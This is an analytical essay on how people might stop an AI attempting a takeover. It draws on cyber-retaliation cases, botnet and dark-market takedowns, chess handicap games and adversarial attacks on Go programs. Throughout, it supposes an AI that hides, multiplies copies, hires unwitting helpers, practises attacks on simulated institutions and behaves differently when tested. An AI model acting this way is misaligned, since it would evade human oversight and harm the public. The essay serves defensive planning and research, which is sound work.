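In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole emails from Democratic Party organisations and officials and helped publish them before the US presidential election. The US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. On 29 December Barack Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on Russia's military intelligence agency (the GRU), its domestic security service and several individuals and companies.

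The expulsions removed some intelligence officers, and Russia lost two useful sites. But these measures came seven weeks after the vote, too late to affect the operation they punished, and they didn't stop the GRU from hacking. In June 2017 its officers released NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Russia had also tried to influence the 2020 election. Russia might have done more without the sanctions, but no one can observe that. Russia didn't retaliate at first, but in July 2017, after Congress had voted for further sanctions, it told the United States to cut its staff in Russia by 755.

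On 5 May 2019, Israel's military announced that it had responded to a hacking attempt by bombing a building in Gaza where, it said, Hamas's hackers worked. Israel said its security teams had already blocked the attempt before the airstrike, so the strike can't have stopped that attack, though it may have disrupted later ones. An Israeli officer claimed that Hamas no longer had any cyber capability, but in February 2020 the Israeli military said Hamas operatives had posed as young women online to infect soldiers' phones.

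The bombing also added little risk of war, because Israel and Gaza's armed groups were already exchanging hundreds of rockets and air strikes that weekend. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a state at peace bombed a hacker's office.

Other interests can limit a state's use of sanctions to answer a cyberattack. Salt Typhoon, a group that the US government links to Chinese intelligence, had broken into American telephone companies. In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company that it accused of direct involvement. The sanctions froze any assets the company had in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it, which may have little effect on a contractor for a foreign intelligence service. In August, agencies from 13 countries were still warning network operators about the campaign, and named the same company. In December,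 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking to protect a trade truce.

In all three cases, the state knew or believed it knew who was responsible, and it could reach something that belonged to them. None of the replies ended the opponent's hacking. Defenders in Israel did stop an attack, but they did so on the networks where it was happening.

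### Do people treat a cyber attack as grounds for force?

NATO has declared that a cyber attack on a member can trigger its collective defence clause, and the response might be military. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, complains that the alliance has apparently had no serious discussion of how bad the attack would have to be to trigger the clause.

The Hoover Institution (2020) describes a debate between an effects-based view, in which a state's response to an attack should depend only on the damage, and a means-based view, in which the weapon matters too. On the effects-based view, a state should respond to the destruction of a power station in the same way whether software or a missile caused it. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested the two views in a survey experiment published in 2019, asking Americans how their country should respond to attacks by different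 means. People were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyber attack than after other attacks, even when they thought the attacks were of similar magnitude.

Experienced players behave in a similar way. Schneider's earlier study of war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 found that players hesitated to launch cyber attacks in a crisis and rarely answered them with force. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a larger game, with 580 players, that varied whether teams could hack their opponent's nuclear command systems and whether their own were vulnerable. Vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger was overconfidence, since players who could hack the other side's systems were drawn to more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces.

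Surveys and games put no one's life at risk, so real leaders might react differently to a long blackout in winter. If people really are reluctant to answer hacking with force, that would help an AI that kept to computer networks, because the public might tolerate damage from hacking that would start a war if bombs had caused it. But these studies concern retaliation between countries, and people who oppose bombing a foreign state over a hack might not object to sending police to a data centre at home.

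### Stopping an attack without frightening anyone

Deterrence by punishment works only if the opponent fears the loss, but denial, which means making the attack fail, doesn't depend on that fear. In the invented example, suppose the defender makes the attack harder and *s* falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The attack is now worth 2, so even the threat to the minor ally, worth 2.7, is enough to deter it. If the opponent has nothing to lose, *L* is 0 and no threat can work, but its attack still fails four times out of five. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy whom Fitzsimmons quotes, prefers denial because an opponent under punishment can decide how much more it can take, and denial removes that choice.

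The conditions for a successful change of domain differ accordingly.

| What the defender needs | To deter by punishment | To deny |
|---|---|---|
| A reachable target | Something the opponent values | Something the attack depends on |
| Attribution | Who is responsible | Where the attack comes from or what sustains it |
| Willingness to bear the cost | The opponent must believe in it beforehand | The defender must pay when the time comes |
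| No worse reply | The opponent must prefer to stop | The opponent must be unable to do worse, or have no time to |

Denial requires less knowledge of the opponent's mind than a threat does. An engineer can disconnect a hijacked machine without knowing who hijacked it or what they care about. But the engineer has to find every machine that matters, while a threat can work against an opponent whose forces remain hidden.

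Identifying the attacker is often less of an obstacle than the harm a response would do to the state's own interests. In 2016 the US government took 83 days to announce sanctions after publicly blaming Russia, and in 2025 it apparently dropped a penalty because it wanted something else from China. Defenders who had to shut down a bank or a power grid to stop an AI would do themselves much more harm, and might hesitate for longer.

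States might not have weeks to decide how to answer a cyberattack. Bahrami and colleagues argue that hacking has so far supported armed force rather than decided conflicts. Caracas briefly lost power as US forces entered Venezuela, for example, but special operations teams carried out the operation. Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks in 2022 did limited damage, and Ukraine recovered quickly. A state can take weeks to answer attacks like these, but Bahrami and colleagues expect AI to let attackers do damage faster than defenders can repair it. If crews can restore 12 substations a day, outages stay short when hackers disable 10 a day. If hackers disable 20, the backlog grows by 8 a day, and a reply that takes ten days arrives when 80 are down.

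This is a forecast, and several of its authors work for companies that build offensive AI tools or sell protection against AI attacks. Also, in the examples they cite, hacking had the most effect when the attacker was already far stronger. But if they are right about speed, defenders would need to prepare their response in other domains before the attack began.

An attacker without a country is especially hard to deter. Morgan and colleagues found that threats do little to deter jihadist groups, whose members are elusive and reject the established order. They recommend limiting what such groups can do, mainly through courts, diplomacy and foreign assistance, with force used only in a restrained, supporting role. An AI could be just as elusive, but it might also have things it wanted to keep, such as money or running copies of itself, which defenders could threaten.

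The threat would work only if the AI expected that holding back would save what was under threat. In their advice on new nuclear states, Morgan and colleagues say that an enemy must be reasonably confident that its restraint will bring restraint in return. An AI that expected deletion either way would have no reason to hold back, so defenders would have to rely on denial.

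## What happened when police and courts went after botnets and dark markets?

Police have used denial against online criminals for more than a decade, because many of the criminals live in countries that won't arrest them. The usual method is a takedown, in which police, courts or companies coordinate to disable a criminal network or market. Takedowns are the closest precedent for responding to a skilled hacker in a domain other than hacking, and researchers have measured how long the effects of several takedowns lasted.

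### What a court can reach

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Instructions normally come from a few command servers. A dark market is a website for illegal goods. Users reach it through Tor, software that hides the location of both the visitor and the server, and usually pay in bitcoin.

Every server is in some country, where a judge can order the hosting company to hand it over. Courts can also give orders to the companies that register domain names, the addresses people and infected machines use to find a site. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied "booters", services that flood a website or home connection with traffic for a fee. The FBI seized 49 booter domain names in December 2022. The owners had registered 43 of them in the United States, and 40 through a single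 company. Dark markets don't need registered domain names because Tor has its own addresses, so investigators have to find the server some other way.

Payments often pass through companies too. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' revenue fell and they switched to cryptocurrency. But bitcoin keeps a public record of every payment, which investigators can study years later. The people who run these services also live somewhere, travel and make mistakes, which gives police chances to identify and arrest them.

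### GameOver Zeus, 2014

The GameOver Zeus botnet stole banking passwords and used them to send victims' money abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the botnet had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers and caused losses of more than $100 million. It also spread Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, sometimes $700 or more, to unlock them. Its designers had infected machines pass instructions to one another, so police couldn't stop the botnet by seizing one central server, as they could with a typical botnet.

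In late May 2014, under orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh, the FBI redirected the infected machines' requests for instructions to substitute servers. Several security companies and police from more than ten countries took part. In July the department told the court that all or nearly all of the active infected machines were contacting only the substitute server (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). Cryptolocker could no longer encrypt files on newly infected computers. Owners and internet providers had reduced infections by only 31%, so most of the machines still carried the malicious software, but the gang no longer controlled them.

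The gang lost in court, but the court order wasn't enough by itself. Engineers still had to defeat the botnet's peer-to-peer design on computer networks, where the gang was strongest. The law gave them permission to do this, along with help from internet companies that the gang couldn't get. Kopytoff (2014) reported that Evgeniy Bogachev, whom prosecutors accused of leading the gang and charged with hacking, fraud and money laundering, was still at large. The United States later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest. In July 2014, security researchers also found a new botnet built from GameOver's code.

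### AlphaBay and Hansa, 2017

AlphaBay was the largest dark market of its time. OCCRP's *Largest Dark Web Marketplace for Illicit Drugs, Firearms, Malware and More* reports that it had more than 250,000 listings for illegal drugs and chemicals, compared with about 14,000 listings on Silk Road, which US authorities had closed in 2013. Investigators defeated both AlphaBay and its smaller rival Hansa, despite their strong anonymity, by finding the people and machines behind them.

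Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, trace the Hansa operation to a tip about the location of the market's server. During the yearlong investigation that followed, Hansa moved to a server in Lithuania, which investigators found through a payment from a Bitcoin address recorded in the old server's logs. Police arrested the administrators in Germany, copied the market onto their own servers and secretly ran it for 27 days. They also turned off the encryption of private messages, which let them read buyers' street addresses.

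While Dutch police were running Hansa, Thai police arrested AlphaBay's founder, Alexandre Cazes, and AlphaBay went offline. According to US court papers, the market's early welcome emails had contained his personal email address. American officials said nothing about the arrest, so many users assumed that the operators had run off with their money, and some moved to Hansa. On 20 July the Dutch police closed Hansa and revealed that they had been running it. The Next Web reported that they passed at least 10,000 buyers' addresses to Europol.

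The police attacked users' trust in dark markets as well as the servers. A Dutch police officer told Krebs on Security (2017) that the aim was for users not to feel safe on any dark market. Buyers had trusted strangers because markets published reviews and held payments until goods arrived.

### TrickBot and Emotet, 2020 and 2021

TrickBot was a botnet that first stole bank passwords and later helped gangs install ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained a US court order against its servers, partly by arguing that TrickBot infringed the copyright in Microsoft's code. Although the gang was very good at writing malware, it couldn't appear in court to contest the claim.

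Microsoft then had to keep up as the TrickBot gang replaced its servers. Microsoft identified 69 servers and disabled 62, then disabled 58 of the 59 that the gang tried to add. Within about a week of announcing the operation, Microsoft said it had eliminated 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure. The botnet survived on what was left. Police arrested two of its programmers in 2021, but only after one had travelled to Miami and the other to South Korea.

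Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to infected computers to other gangs, including the TrickBot gang. German investigators opened their case in August 2018. On 27 January 2021, police from eight countries took over several hundred of Emotet's servers and redirected the infected machines to servers of their own. In April, German police used this control to send the machines a file that removed Emotet.

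In November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, researchers saw computers infected with TrickBot downloading a new version of Emotet. Emotet's operators had lost their old machines, but police had not cut them off from their business partners, and they were rebuilding with access from TrickBot, which Microsoft had failed to destroy. This resembles the best-shot rule, since one surviving service was enough to revive another.

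### LockBit, 2024

LockBit rented its ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into organisations and shared the ransom with it. It was strong in hacking and extortion, but it relied on its reputation. Affiliates had to believe that LockBit would protect their identities, and victims had to believe that it would delete their stolen data if they paid.

In February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and took over the site where LockBit published stolen files. They then used the site to publish information about LockBit. Affiliates who logged in found messages saying the police had their details. The NCA also announced that LockBit had kept data belonging to victims who had paid. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, as the group's leader and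 imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky for victims in those countries to pay.

LockBit opened a new site within five days. By the NCA's count, however, its active affiliates fell from 194 to 69, and its monthly attacks in Britain dropped by 73%. The NCA was assessing its own operation, and affiliates who left could still carry out attacks with other groups' software. LockBit released a new version of its ransomware in September 2025.

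### Operation Endgame, 2024 to 2026

European and North American police have since turned takedowns into a continuing campaign called Operation Endgame, which focuses on the malware that criminals use to get into a computer before they install ransomware or steal data. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 police arrested four suspects, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 domain names. They later used a captured database to go after the botnets' customers, according to ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting*.

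The May 2025 phase took down about 300 servers. Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware* describes its targets as new variants and successor groups that appeared after the first takedowns. Riehle (2025), in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, lists TrickBot among the targets, more than four years after Microsoft's operation against it. Another target, DanaBot, was active again by November, when TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* covered the next phase.

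Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that in June 2026 police disabled 326 servers and 142 domain names belonging to three malware services. Microsoft had linked two of those services to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, according to Security Affairs' *Europol Disrupts StealC and Amadey Malware Infrastructure in Operation Endgame*. So after two years of Endgame, criminals could still find large numbers of new victims. Infections might have been higher without the operation, but we can't tell from the number of servers seized.

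### How long the effects last

Researchers have better evidence on booters and dark markets, because they can count attacks and sales before and after the police act.

| Action | What researchers measured | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of 15 booters, December 2018 | Attack traffic | Fell | About six weeks |
| Seizure of 48 booters, December 2022 | Attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40% | At most about six weeks |
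| Seizure of 11 booters, May 2023 | Attacks worldwide | No clear change | None |
| Closure of three large dark markets, November 2014 | Sales on five markets | Fell, then roughly doubled | About nine weeks |
| 24 dark-market closures, 2011–2019 | Total trade in bitcoin | Fell | Nine days on average, median three |

In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary fall after the 2018 seizures. Vu and colleagues compared four datasets on the later seizures. About half of the booters seized in December 2022 returned, typically within a day, though their new sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers moved to surviving or new services. Attacks often dip at Christmas anyway, so the seizures may have caused only part of the fall.

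All 11 booters seized in May 2023 came back, and nine of them had already lost a site the previous December. Half of those nine had a new site running within about an hour of registering its address. The December seizures seem to have driven out the less committed operators and left those who were quickest to recover.

If every takedown cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, one takedown every 20 weeks, roughly the gap between these two waves, would reduce attacks by 9% on average. A takedown every four years, the previous interval, would reduce them by less than 1%. Even 9% is a high estimate, because the second wave had no clear effect.

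Vu and colleagues also describe a cheaper measure that lasted longer. For six months from December 2017, the NCA spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people in Britain that such attacks were illegal. The advertisements were aimed at young, often unskilled customers, many of whom believed booters were legal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended.

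### Why dark markets recover

In November 2014, Operation Onymous closed three large dark markets and led to 17 arrests. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) used customer reviews to estimate sales on those markets and on two large ones that the police had left alone. Sales also fell on the two surviving markets, so the operation frightened people there as well. By early 2015 sales had rebounded, and they soon far exceeded their earlier level. Prices barely moved, which suggests that buyers never faced a serious shortage.

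The recovery didn't depend on the same sellers. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 8% were selling under a recognisable name on the two surviving markets 12 weeks later. Others may have changed their names, moved elsewhere or quit. Trade had been growing before the operation, and the data had too many gaps for statistical tests, so the later growth can't be attributed to the operation.

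The 24 closures in the table include police raids and exit scams, in which a market's operators disappear with its customers' money. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) followed the bitcoin payments and found that about two thirds of the users who moved after a closure chose the same new market, usually the one with the most trade. The median user who moved had traded about ten times as much as the median user who didn't. Closures therefore scared off mainly small customers, who contributed least to total trade.

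The Hansa deception affected sellers differently from an ordinary closure. Van Wegberg and Verburgh examined 220 sellers who joined a rival, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. About half had come from AlphaBay, 8% had sold on both markets, and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. (The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but its count of 131 traceable sellers fits 50%.) The other 40% had no recorded past. Some were probably beginners, but others may have abandoned their old identities and the good reviews that brought in customers.

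Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, which would also explain why so few of its sellers turned up. But among the 131 with a traceable past, about a third had changed their username, their encryption key or both. Even so, the European drugs agency, quoted in Chua (2021), found that total revenue and trade did not appear to have suffered. But in one study reported by CityNews, Australian researchers found that international police operations reduced the supply of the drugs they studied and raised their prices.

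### Arresting an AI's helpers

Much of this success came from human mistakes. The FBI arrested Silk Road's founder while he was logged in as its administrator. Cazes lived in Bangkok, where police could find him. An AI has no body to arrest or extradite, but it could still make some of the same mistakes, such as reusing a Bitcoin address.

The people an AI relied on to host its copies, move its money and repair its equipment would be as exposed as any criminal's helpers. Like LockBit's affiliates, they could leave if they thought the police knew their names. Defenders could pose as the AI to hire helpers, or pose as a willing host, much as Dutch police posed as Hansa's administrators. Helpers who didn't know they were working for an AI might stop as soon as they were told. These methods would fail against helpers who were in a safe haven or who feared the AI more than the police.

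The botnet operations are less encouraging. An infected computer in a botnet does little without instructions, so police could stop hundreds of thousands of machines by controlling the source of those instructions. A complete copy of an AI could decide for itself what to do next. Suppose a takedown disabled 94% of 1,000 independent copies, the same share as Microsoft's. If the remaining 60 doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 again in just over four days. Disabling 99.9% would leave one copy, which would take about ten days to reach 1,000. The doubling time is hypothetical, and a shortage of suitable computers could make it much longer, but a takedown that missed any copies would gain little time unless it also stopped them from multiplying.

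The criminals were also not much better at hacking than their opponents. LockBit's leader said that police had probably got in through a known flaw in web software he had neglected to update. In the GameOver and Emotet operations, investigators used court orders to get access and then beat the criminals on the networks themselves. On the invented profile, the two sides would have had fairly equal hacking scores, and the law gave investigators the advantage. If an AI scored 9 in hacking and the defenders scored 5, the defenders might obtain the same court orders but be unable to carry out the technical part.

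These cases may make an AI look harder to stop than it would be. Dark markets and booters recovered largely because their customers still wanted drugs or attacks, and other criminals were ready to supply them. An AI trying to take power has no customers who would switch to a competitor if defenders destroyed it. However, an AI could stay hidden, while markets have to remain easy for buyers to find, which also helps the police.

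Timing would matter more against an AI than it does in ordinary policing. Six weeks with fewer attacks is a poor result for an expensive operation against booters, but the same respite from an AI might give defenders enough time to disconnect power stations or warn banks. They would need to act much sooner than the police did in the Hansa investigation, which took a year, or the Emotet one, which took nearly two and a half. Those police could wait because the criminals wanted to keep making money. An investigation that began with an AI's first attack might finish long after the conflict had ended, so courts, hosting companies and police in different countries would have to agree beforehand on who could order a shutdown and who would carry it out.

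## What do superhuman chess and Go programs show about choosing the game?

Police and botnet gangs were roughly equal in skill, so takedowns are poor evidence about a fight with a far more skilled opponent. Chess and Go are better evidence on that point because programs now beat the best people by a wide margin, and players have tried many ways of changing the terms of play to give people a chance.

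### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, uses chess to explain how people could be confident of losing to a superior intelligence without knowing how they would lose. In a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. A weak player watching the game can predict that Kasparov will win but not which moves he will make, since anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does. By this reasoning, people who can't think of a way for an AI to defeat them still have little reason to feel safe.

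Chess ratings put numbers on the prediction. In the Elo system, a player whose opponent is rated *d* points higher can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player about 9%. A casual player rated 1100 who meets the chess program Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, can expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games.

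These ratings measure strength at one game, in which both sides start with equal armies and obey the same rules. Stockfish would have a lower rating if it always started without a queen. So we can use Yudkowsky's argument to predict the winner of a given conflict only if we already know which side is stronger in it, counting resources as well as skill. If an AI's abilities are uneven, which side is stronger may depend on the domain.

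The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, dispute the comparison on other grounds. They accept that AI may far surpass people at hacking, engineering and much of science, but they think superior intelligence helps less as plans get longer, because the world is chaotic. Better computers have greatly improved forecasts of next week's weather, but a forecast for a given day next year is still little better than the seasonal average. A chess program, by contrast, can sacrifice its queen for an advantage many moves later because nothing outside the board will interfere.

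An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and a person gets each step right 90% of the time while an AI gets it right 99% of the time. The person completes the whole plan 35% of the time and the AI 90%. Now suppose each step also carries a 30% chance that something neither could foresee ruins the plan. The person then succeeds 1% of the time and the AI less than 3%, so the AI's lead shrinks from about 56 percentage points to less than 2. Both would do better if they could change the plan after each surprise.

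Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because the differences between Swedish men are small compared with the gap people worry about between AI and humans, and companies also choose leaders for other qualities.

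Barak and Edelman conclude that the contest to worry about is between an AI with its own long-term plans and people helped by AI systems with only short-term goals. They doubt that the first side would have an overwhelming advantage. A reader raised an objection that applies the best-shot rule to plans: an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, while Barak and Edelman have to rule out every such strategy.

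Their argument is also weaker against a fast attack. They count hacking among the short-term skills where AI will have the greatest advantage, and a takeover attempt that lasted a few days might end before chaos had much effect. The argument would be more relevant afterward, when the AI had to keep control of a large society for years.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that complexity makes skill matter more. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw with a careful child. Chess has more room for skill, and Go has still more. If this pattern extends to the real world, a superior intelligence would have a greater advantage there than in any game. Both sides agree that the world is more complicated than chess, but they disagree about whether the extra complexity consists mostly of opportunities that a cleverer player can find or of accidents that nobody can predict. Games can't settle this,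 but they can show how much skill helps when the sides start with unequal resources.

### Stockfish without a queen

In chess, a stronger player can offer "odds" by starting without one or more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds games to test a claim by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In 2023, titotal, who is rated about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at several handicaps.

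| Stockfish's missing pieces | titotal's result |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 of 10 games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Won about 2% |
| Knight | Lost every game |

The samples are small. The result for two bishops seems to rest on four games, and the 2% is one win after about 50 attempts. Even so, an extra queen turned a nearly hopeless match into an easy one, which shows that enough extra material can outweigh an enormous difference in skill.

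titotal won by exchanging pieces. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, the game began with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. If each side lost its bishops and knights, the count would be 27 against 18, a lead of 50%. Exchanges also left Stockfish with fewer pieces with which to set traps. The rules stayed the same, but titotal was choosing the battlefield within them, by steering towards simple positions where skill counted for less.

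An extra rook helped much less than its nominal value suggests. Rooks start in the corners and usually become useful late in the game, so titotal had to play the opening on roughly equal terms. By the time the extra rook became useful, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. People defending themselves against an AI could have the same problem if their armies, courts or factories are powerful but can't act until the fight is nearly over.

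A player also needs some skill to use an advantage. As a child, titotal often lost to their father even when he played without a queen. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon give a piece away. In a contest with AI, people might use an advantage as well as the master or as poorly as the child, depending on how well they understood what was happening.

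### Programs built to play a piece down

Critics replied that nobody had built Stockfish to play with a handicap. It searches for the best move against an opponent who will also find the best reply. If it starts without a queen, it should lose to such an opponent whatever it does, so its search does little to favor moves that would confuse a human.

*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the difference with rock, paper, scissors. A player who chooses at random with equal chances breaks even on average, even against someone who plays rock half the time. Always playing paper would beat that opponent 50% of the time and lose only 25%, but the player risks becoming predictable. A program that is behind needs the second approach, because sound play alone would lose slowly.

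Volunteers took up the problem with Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary versions played badly, and worse as the volunteers removed more pieces. With a bishop missing, the program seemed to play as if the bishop were still there. The volunteers first adjusted a setting called contempt, which makes the program predict weaker replies and avoid exchanges. Then they trained new networks for handicap games.

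*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that when earlier versions examined too many possibilities, they began to resemble ordinary chess programs and played handicap games worse. A new search method corrected this and added about 150 rating points against people online.

The specialised versions have done far better than Stockfish did. In the table, draws count half a point to each side.

| Handicap | Human opponents | Time for each player | Leela's score |
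|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, then world no. 2 | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
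| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drew |

*Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) reported the first of Nakamura's losses, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gave the scores of all three matches. The games against top grandmasters probably include Nakamura's at rook odds. Xiong's result, from March 2026, is the latest in the table. According to *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), Xiong had a losing record on the first day but was the only player to win that challenge, after several other grandmasters had failed.

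*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that AlphaZero, the program Leela is modelled on, would drop from a rating of about 3500 to about 1500 without its queen, so a grandmaster would easily beat it. Nobody had tested this. By late 2024, the version of Leela trained to play without a queen was performing at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time allowed. A good grandmaster can probably still beat it, but the estimate was hundreds of points too low. Safety margins measured against today's AI could be overestimated in the same way, because they may shrink once someone trains a system to fight at a disadvantage.

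The Leela results raise the estimate of how much extra material it takes to outweigh skill, but a large enough advantage still wins. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela after about nine tries when it lacked both bishops and both knights. With only a queen, two rooks and its pawns, the program had too few pieces to keep creating threats.

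### Time as a handicap

Most of the record comes from fast games, which favor computers. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that such games prove little because people make simple errors when rushed. Kaufman, who runs the handicap programs on home computers, agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that titled players will rarely play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

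The best evidence on this comes from a tournament in November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which people had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one computer. When it started without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players rated 2166 on average. Many of the players were young and probably better than their ratings. Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97% in a later computer analysis.

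Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a level of about 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games and 2909 in blitz games against top grandmasters. By the developers' rough conversion of 70 rating points to one point of material, the difference is worth 8.4 points of material, nearly a queen. That figure is imprecise because the comparison mixes different players and kinds of rating, but more time clearly helped people about as much as an extra major piece would have. Defenders who could slow an AI's attack might gain as much as they would from a large increase in resources.

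Leela's success also depends on which side gets the kind of position that suits it. People try to exchange pieces and simplify, while the program tries to keep the board crowded. Kaufman explains that being down by 9 to 8 is better than being down by 5 to 4. The humans who won in Jerusalem simplified into winning endgames, while most of those who lost made mistakes in complicated positions.

A player can also aim for a draw. Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, drew five and won none of 14 blitz games against Leela, which played without a rook. In at least two of the draws, he blocked the board with pawns and moved his king back and forth until the game ended. A deadlock might be good enough for defenders if the AI had to win outright to take control, but a draw is easier to get against Leela than it would be against a real enemy. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so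 it often accepts an early draw when the opening has gone badly.

The online results may overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who are losing keep trying. People also improve with practice. One commenter with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost the first few games against Leela when it played without a queen, gradually worked out how to play, and needed about 70 games to get above 50%. In a conflict over control of a country, defenders couldn't practice against the real opponent this way unless they had arranged it beforehand.

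### How weak programs beat a strong one at Go

Handicap games give people extra resources. The attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, needed none because researchers found positions that the program evaluates incorrectly.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opposing program, or adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see its response, but they couldn't look inside it.

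The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained a second adversary.

The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, because KataGo fails to detect the danger. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, so more search reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

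The adversary plays badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Professionals also beat amateurs, so no ranking from strongest to weakest fits these results. Expecting the stronger player to win gives the wrong answer when the adversary plays KataGo. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

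After the adversary found the weakness, people studied its games, learned how to build the trap and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program in early 2023. The same trap worked against programs the adversary had never played, which suggests that systems trained in similar ways can share a weakness.

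Finding the trap was much harder than copying it. KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 days of work by a powerful graphics chip, and the second adversary needed up to 14% as much, or roughly 2,000 days. The adversary lost as many games as it needed to in order to learn, which used up only computing time, and KataGo did not change throughout.

Defenders in a real conflict would rarely get so many attempts. Suppose they know of 20 possible weaknesses in an AI, only one of which is real, and they have time to try three before the AI wins. Their chance of finding the real one is 15%. If they had tested all 20 on a copy of the AI beforehand, they would know which one to use. Developers have copies of their own systems, so such testing is possible, though it would be less useful if the AI behaved differently in tests or changed after escaping.

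AI can also use this method against people. Leela's handicap versions used a model of how people play to learn to exploit typical human mistakes. An AI could practise against simulated banks or power companies in the same way. Large institutions change their habits slowly, which makes them somewhat like the frozen copy of KataGo.

### Repairs that protected against the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others.

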